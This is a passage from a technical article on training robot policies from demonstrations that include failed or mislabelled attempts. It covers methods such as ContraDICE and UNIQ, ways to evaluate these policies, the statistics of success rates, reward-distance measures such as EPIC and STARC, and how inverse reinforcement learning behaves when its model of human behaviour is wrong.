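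Amin and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then improved it on tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These are strong results for real robots, but they reflect several changes at once, including new practice data and human corrections, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the failed attempts.

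Not every developer keeps the failures: those of MolmoAct2 used only the successful episodes from DROID.

### Good, bad and unlabelled recordings

Some practitioners cannot let a robot practise, and have only a few labelled demonstrations alongside a large unlabelled set. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, designed a method called ContraDICE for this case. Let d, d_G and d_B be the occupancies (shares of time on each state-action pair) of the policy, the good demonstrations and the bad ones. The method minimises

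KL(d ‖ d_G) − α KL(d ‖ d_B)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first term pulls the policy towards the good data, and the second, weighted by α, pushes it away from the bad data.

Pushing away from something can make an optimisation problem unstable, because there may be no limit to how far away is best. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex, and so has no misleading local minima, if α is at most 1. Expanding the two divergences shows why:

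(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + α Σ d log d_B

The last two terms are linear in d, and Σ d log d is convex. The sum is therefore convex as long as 1 − α is not negative.

If we ignore the limits that physics places on the policy, the solution for α below 1 is

d ∝ (d_G / d_B^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose that good demonstrations spend 50% of their time approaching, 45% carrying and 5% in states that risk a drop. For bad demonstrations, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The ideal policy then depends on α as follows:

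| α | Approaching | Carrying | Risking a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 97% | Almost 0% |

A moderate α removes most of the risky behaviour and leaves the rest largely intact. When α is close to 1, the method also avoids approaching the can, because the bad demonstrations include that step too. A real policy cannot carry the can without approaching it, so physical limits would prevent the most extreme result, but a high α would still push the policy away from approaching the can. Convexity makes the problem easier to solve but does not guarantee a sensible solution.

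ContraDICE outperformed earlier methods on standard simulated benchmarks, with and without bad demonstrations. *UNIQ* (2024) covers the harder case in which no good demonstrations are available. It moves the policy away from the undesired demonstrations and uses the unlabelled set as a source of alternative behaviour. This suits medical treatment records, where bad outcomes may be easier to identify than ideal decisions. However, if most of the unlabelled recordings are poor, a policy that avoids the worst behaviour may still be poor.

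### When failures are worth keeping

Failures are most useful when successes are scarce. With 1,000 successes and 50 failures, discarding the failures makes little difference, and a policy trained on the successes may rarely enter the states that the failures cover. If there are only 10 successes and 50 failures, the failures provide most of the information about unusual starting positions and about where the task becomes difficult. Shiarlis and colleagues found the largest benefit in this situation.

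A learner can also get more from a near miss than from a larger failure. When a ball lands just short of the basket, the learner can infer almost exactly how hard to launch the next one. It learns much less from an operator who wanders away from the task or knocks over the table, because there are countless ways to avoid doing that. The cause of a near miss is easier to find too, because the trajectory differs from successful ones in only a few steps.

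Wrong labels do more harm when an algorithm uses failures as negative evidence than when it filters them out. In the earlier example based on *OSCAR*, 306 of the 396 demonstrations the judge flagged as failures (77%) were successful. A filter would lose those 306 demonstrations, but a method that moves away from the flagged group would learn to avoid mostly good behaviour. A policy that takes the label as an input is probably safer, because it still learns from the mislabelled demonstrations without learning to avoid them.

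Adding constraints from failures does not help if those constraints are wrong. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, proves that enforcing stricter conditions on failures can only shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. Its failures are pairs of outputs rather than crashed trajectories, but the same reasoning applies to both. A mislabelled failure also shrinks the set, and may exclude the true reward.

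With few failures, a method can also penalize a feature that the failures share only by coincidence. Suppose three demonstrations failed, each with 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the operator approached from the left. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, there is a 99.7% chance that all three failures match on at least one. If all three happened to approach from the left and the policy does so half the time, IRL from failure penalizes that direction half as much as dropping the can. With ten failures, the chance of a match across all of them falls to about 4%. It is therefore best to leave out features that the practitioner knows are irrelevant.

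Chance also affects outcomes. Suppose operators threw the can towards the bin 50 times and succeeded 10 times, and carried it 5 times and always succeeded. A policy conditioned on success would imitate the 15 successful attempts, so it would throw the can two thirds of the time and succeed in only 47% of attempts. Filtering by outcome would have the same effect. Comparing each method's average outcome with the overall average solves the problem. Throws succeed 20% of the time, below the overall average of 27%, so every throw receives a bad label. The comparison needs enough repetitions to average out luck, and a value function trained on a few attempts may still rate a lucky throw as good.

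If the cause of a failure is unclear, a practitioner can still train on the part of the recording known to be sound, such as the approach to the can, and mask the rest.

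## Checking whether the intended behaviour was recovered

The usual check on a supervised model is how well it predicts held-out data. On a contaminated set, this check rewards copying mistakes, because the held-out demonstrations contain the same mistakes. Near the bin's edge, where operators dropped the can on 10 of 12 visits, a clone that copies those frequencies has an average held-out loss of 0.45 per step. A policy that drops the can there only 1% of the time is better at the task but has a much higher loss of 3.84.

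### Held-out error and real success

Taking the failures out of the held-out set solves that problem, but a low error doesn't guarantee success. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm dropping a ball in a basket. The paper compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real attempts. Within each kind, policies with lower errors succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, error did not predict success. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, although this mismatch is partly due to Cowling measuring errors over different numbers of future actions.

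That policy's arm never left its resting position in 96% of attempts. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the operator always moves. The recordings began with idle time. In a paired comparison, trimming it raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the held-out error got slightly worse. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports the same problem with idle starts in simulation. In that study, trimming helped policies trained on a single task, but a large pretrained policy got worse and more often began a task that nobody had asked for.

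Held-out loss is also a poor way to choose which version of a policy to keep. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robot chess, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest held-out loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%. A safer approach is to fix the stopping point in advance and use it for every method being compared.

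### What to count when the policy runs

A success rate does not show whether the policy has stopped making the mistakes in the data, so the evaluator should also count those mistakes. *A Careful Examination* used lists of yes-or-no questions for this, such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it. A second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with 2.3% of the success marks and 6.3% of all the answers. Differences of a few percentage points between policies can therefore come from how the attempts were marked.

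The drop rate should be calculated as a share of carries, because a policy can't drop a can it never picks up. The choice of denominator can also greatly change success rates. In Cowling's results, one policy succeeded in 38% of all attempts and another in 73%, but when only attempts in which the arm moved were counted, the rates were 71% and 73%. Nearly all the difference came from the first policy's failures to start.

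Ordinary starting positions may rarely lead to the states where the demonstrators failed. Suppose a policy reaches the bin's edge in 2% of attempts and drops the can on five visits out of six. Fifty ordinary attempts would then have a 43% chance of including no such drop. If the evaluator starts the robot at the edge, five attempts are enough to reveal the problem, because the chance of seeing no drop is 1 in 7,776.

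A practitioner can choose these positions by taking the frame just before the root cause in several failed demonstrations. A simulator can restore such a frame exactly. On a real robot, the evaluators in *A Careful Examination* laid a target image over the live camera view and moved the objects until the two matched. They did not know which policy was running, and they tested every policy in random order from one arrangement before setting up the next. The same precautions suit tests near past failures, where small differences in the setup can decide the outcome. The results should report both how often the policy reaches the dangerous state from ordinary starts and how often it fails from there.

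### Controls

| Training set | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations, no treatment | Whether the method helps at all |
| Only demonstrations known to be good | How close the method comes to perfect filtering |
| A random subset as large as the filtered set | Whether the choice of demonstrations matters, or only their number |
| Several contamination rates, including zero | Where the method starts to help, and what it costs on clean data |

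Random removal has equivalents for the other responses to failed trajectories. For a weighting method, the evaluator can shuffle the weights among the demonstrations, which keeps the effective number of examples the same. For a method that learns from failures, the evaluator can shuffle the success and failure labels. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a control of this kind for a method that sorts clean from noisy data and then repairs the noisy part. The repair still improved the data when the sorting was random, so sorting accounts for only part of the improvement.

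The oracle-clean baseline is an upper bound for methods that only filter out failures, but a method that also learns from the failures may do better. If a set has 120 good and 80 failed demonstrations, comparing against a policy trained on 200 good ones would show how much performance is lost because 80 of the demonstrations failed.

In a sweep over contamination rates, replacing good demonstrations with failed ones also reduces the number of good demonstrations, so either change could cause a decline in performance. Adding 0, 11, 25 and 67 failures to the same 100 good demonstrations gives rates of about 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of trajectories, and any decline then comes from the failures. Published results from separate experiments can't replace this sweep. Bedi, for example, tested contamination rates of 40% and 80%, but in different simulators and with different numbers of demonstrations.

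### How many attempts are enough

In Bedi's audit, the best filter for early releases raised the success rate from 36% to 48%. With n attempts for each policy, the standard error of the difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With 50 attempts per policy, the standard error of the difference is 9.8 percentage points, so the 12-point gain is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good policies would differ by at least 12 points in about 22% of such tests. With 150 attempts per policy, the total over Bedi's three training runs, the gain is 2.1 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur in about 3% of tests.

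Even that overstates the evidence, because the filter was the best of seven. If seven useless filters were tested independently, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one would look significant 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a gain of about 2.7 standard errors.

The calculation also ignores variation between training runs. Let k be the number of runs per condition, n the attempts per run, and σ the standard deviation of the runs' true success rates, assumed equal in both conditions. The squared standard error becomes

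2σ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (kn)

The table gives the size of the 12-point gain in standard errors:

| Runs per condition | Attempts per run | No variation between runs | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Spreading the same 150 attempts over ten runs is better than concentrating them on three, if training ten times is practical. Bedi's runs had a standard deviation of 4.3 points in both conditions, which is less than the 7 points or so that chance alone should produce with 50 attempts per run. Three runs are too few to establish that σ is small. It can be very large on a real robot. When Cowling trained one kind of policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

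Small tests are common and very imprecise. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error at about 30 points either way for ten attempts and 10 points for 100, when the success rate is near 50%. A hundred attempts are enough to describe one policy but not to separate two similar ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 attempts per policy. By the same reasoning, detecting the difference between 36% and 48% requires roughly 260.

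Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce these numbers. The comparison then depends only on the positions where the outcomes differ. If only the first policy succeeds at b positions and only the second at c, the difference between the policies, measured in standard errors, is (b − c)/√(b + c). Over 150 shared positions, a 12-point gain means b − c = 18. If the two policies' outcomes are unrelated, they will differ at about 74 positions, and the gain is again 2.1 standard errors. If the policies mostly succeed and fail at the same positions and their outcomes differ at only 30, the gain is 3.3 standard errors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference.

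An evaluator can also stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, if the test allows for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a test, which can also use partial credit for completed steps. It needed up to 70% fewer attempts than a test of fixed size. Partial credit is useful for measuring overall skill, but an attempt that ends in a dropped can may still score well, so drops need to be counted separately.

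### Measuring a learnt reward

For a reward function, the most direct measure is regret. The evaluator trains a policy on the learnt reward and measures how much true reward it loses:

regret = J(best policy under the true reward) − J(policy trained on the learnt reward)

Here J is the expected total of the true reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that testing a learned reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of computation, and that a poor result may come from the policy training rather than the learned reward. Training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, as Schwarzer and colleagues did, helps to separate the two causes.

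Comparing the two reward functions directly avoids training a policy, but the plain difference between their numbers is misleading. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and leaves the best behaviour the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that allows for this. It first adjusts each reward function:

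C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted functions, the distance is

EPIC = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The EPIC distance between two rewards runs from 0 if they are equivalent to 1 if they are opposite. It stays the same if either reward is multiplied by a positive constant or has potential shaping added, a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. For example, shaping might give the robot a bonus for moving towards the bin and deduct it when the robot moves away. Neither change affects which policies are better. As the EPIC distance approaches zero, so does the regret.

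EPIC does not account for physics, so it also compares rewards for impossible events, such as the can jumping from one bin to the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues therefore proposed STARC (standardised reward comparison), which uses the probability of each next state. Like EPIC, STARC disregards some differences between rewards, but it also disregards changes in how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically in that environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that STARC gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of regret. However, STARC ignores differences that would matter if the physics changed.

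An inferred reward function can be a small distance from the true one and still cause a serious planning error. Suppose the true rewards for a fast path, a slow path and a crash are 0, −1 and −50, and the Boltzmann model infers 0, −1 and −2.94, as in the earlier crash example. In a task with one state, STARC subtracts each function's mean, scales the results to length 1, and halves the distance between them. This gives 0.16, and so does EPIC if all three options count equally. A planner using the inferred rewards would accept a 34% crash risk on the fast path to avoid the slow path. At that risk, the fast path has a true expected reward of −17, compared with −1 for the slow path, so the planner could lose 16 points on a scale of 50.

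All these measures require the true reward, so they can be used only in simulations and practice tasks. With real recordings, a practitioner can check whether the learnt reward ranks hand-labelled successes above failures. This check covers only states like those in the sample, and a policy that maximises the reward may reach other states, so the trained policy still needs the tests described above.

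### When the model of human behaviour is wrong

IRL theory can show in advance which kinds of human error are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study an algorithm that is based on the Boltzmann model but learns from a person who follows some other rule. They proved that, with unlimited data, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. They also proved that a rule that violates this condition can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

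Ranking every policy correctly is a stricter requirement, and necessary if the available policies are all imperfect. The only error that this ranking is sure to survive is a wrong value of β. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no protection against any departure. The table applies these results to slips, for an algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model:

| What the person really does | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
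|---|---|---|
| Chooses with a different β | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Slips evenly across all actions | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Slips towards one wrong action, less often than taking the right one | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Takes a wrong action most often in some state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Discounts later rewards at a different rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
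| Expects different physics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Evenly spread lapses do not change the optimal policy because they add the same amount to every action's probability. This guarantee is consistent with the understated crash penalty because it covers only the task as demonstrated, not a shortcut with a risk that the operators never faced.

The fourth row describes the bin's edge. If the algorithm can give every state and action its own reward, it can explain 10 drops in 12 visits by making a drop the best action there. IRL's advantage over cloning in such states therefore depends on restricting the reward, for example by using a single penalty for drops that applies everywhere. The theorem does not cover a restricted reward that cannot reproduce the observed behaviour.

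Later results are more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors with STARC and prove that a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the physics can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. This result applies to some systematic errors, such as when an operator misjudges how quickly the can slips and so acts on different physics. They also prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann, an arbitrarily small change in what people do can correspond to a nearly opposite reward.

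That is possible because someone who is almost indifferent between two actions behaves nearly the same whichever one they prefer. With β = 1, a value gap of 0.01 makes the better action 50.25% likely, and reversing the gap makes it 49.75% likely. Telling these two opposite rewards apart would take about 150,000 choices. When operators have strong preferences, far fewer choices can show which action they prefer, so this worst case should matter less for dropping a can than for choosing between two similar routes.

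Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct a disastrous worst case, but regard it as unlikely in practice. They prove a more encouraging bound for cases where the log-probability of each action curves downwards strongly enough, by at least a constant c, as the reward parameters θ change:

E‖θ_learnt − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

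The divergence on the right measures how far the person's choices depart from the model, and rare slips can dominate it. In the earlier table of three actions, with β = 20 and a lapse rate of 3%, the divergence is 0.15, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of opening the gripper. Assuming a β of 10 for someone whose true β is 20 gives a divergence of only 0.07. Adding a lapse term to the model could tighten the bound more than refining the estimate of β.

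Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred landing position became more accurate as the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards the players' actual behaviour. This is useful evidence about a shared human error, but the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers did not try to infer a crash penalty. Skalse and Abate object that the curvature condition is hard to check and that distance between reward parameters can be misleading.

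In simulations for *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did much more harm than the biases themselves did when the algorithm accounted for them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the assumption is tolerable if a reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour in every environment. The learnt reward then transfers about as well as the person performs. This condition covers someone slightly mistaken about the goal, but not lapses that shrink a crash penalty from 50 to 2.94.

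### A repeated mistake or an unusual preference

Suppose an operator always puts the can down 5 cm to the left of the bin's centre. The camera angle may be misleading, or the operator may want to leave room for another can. Both explanations predict the same actions in every recorded state, so by Bayes' rule the recordings do not change their relative probabilities. A good fit does not show which explanation is right either, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, an algorithm with the wrong model of behaviour still finds a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own.

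Learning the model of behaviour from the same recordings does not remove the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model always admits some useless answers. One combination that fits any recording is that the operator was flawless and wanted every movement exactly as it happened.

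Recordings made under different conditions can distinguish between the explanations. If the practitioner moves the camera and the can lands to the right, the operator was probably misjudging the distance. If it still lands on the left, a preference becomes more likely, although a bad motor habit would produce the same result.

An operator's success and failure marks can also help distinguish a mistake from a preference without new demonstrations. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and that an operator who misjudges the position marks 40% of these placements as failures, while one who wanted them there marks 5%. A failure mark then makes a mistake eight times as likely as a preference. A success mark favours a preference by only 1.6 to 1, because an operator who cannot see the error will usually report success. Further marks from the same operator add less, since the same misjudgement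 affects them all.

A correction is more specific. If the operator nudges the can 5 cm to the right after putting it down, the recording shows which position they prefer and by how much the first one missed. The absence of a correction is only weak evidence that the placement was right, because the operator may have overlooked the error or decided it wasn't worth fixing.

The easiest check is often to show the operator photographs of a centred can and an off-centre one and ask which is better. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they choose the one they prefer 95% of the time, so one answer multiplies the odds by 19. The photographs should come from a different camera, or they may hide the error that caused the problem. The answer shows which position the operator prefers but not how strongly. Measuring the strength of the preference requires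 choices involving risk or delay.

### Comparing filters, weights and robust losses

A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compare filtering, weighting and robust losses on the same data with real failures. Bedi's audit compares only filters, on injected faults. Sojib and colleagues compare two ways of weighting non-expert demonstrations. Miyamoto and colleagues come closer to using accidental failures productively. Their method learns how failed demonstrations differ from successful ones and feeds this into the policy's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the input counts. A score computed after training then identifies the failures worth keeping. This improved success rates in simulation, but the study examines which failures to add and does not rank filtering, weighting and robust losses against each other.

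A fair comparison would give every method the same information. A filter with 20 trusted demonstrations has an advantage over a robust loss with none, so the robust method should at least get the same 20 to choose its settings. Each family of methods would also need the same policy network and as much tuning as the others.

Such comparisons may be scarce because they take so long to run. Testing three methods and three controls at three contamination rates, with five training runs each and 50 attempts per run, requires 4,500 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, that is 150 hours on a real robot. A simulator could run them in far less time using recordings of real operators' accidents, such as those from the virtual-reality grasping experiments of Xie and colleagues.
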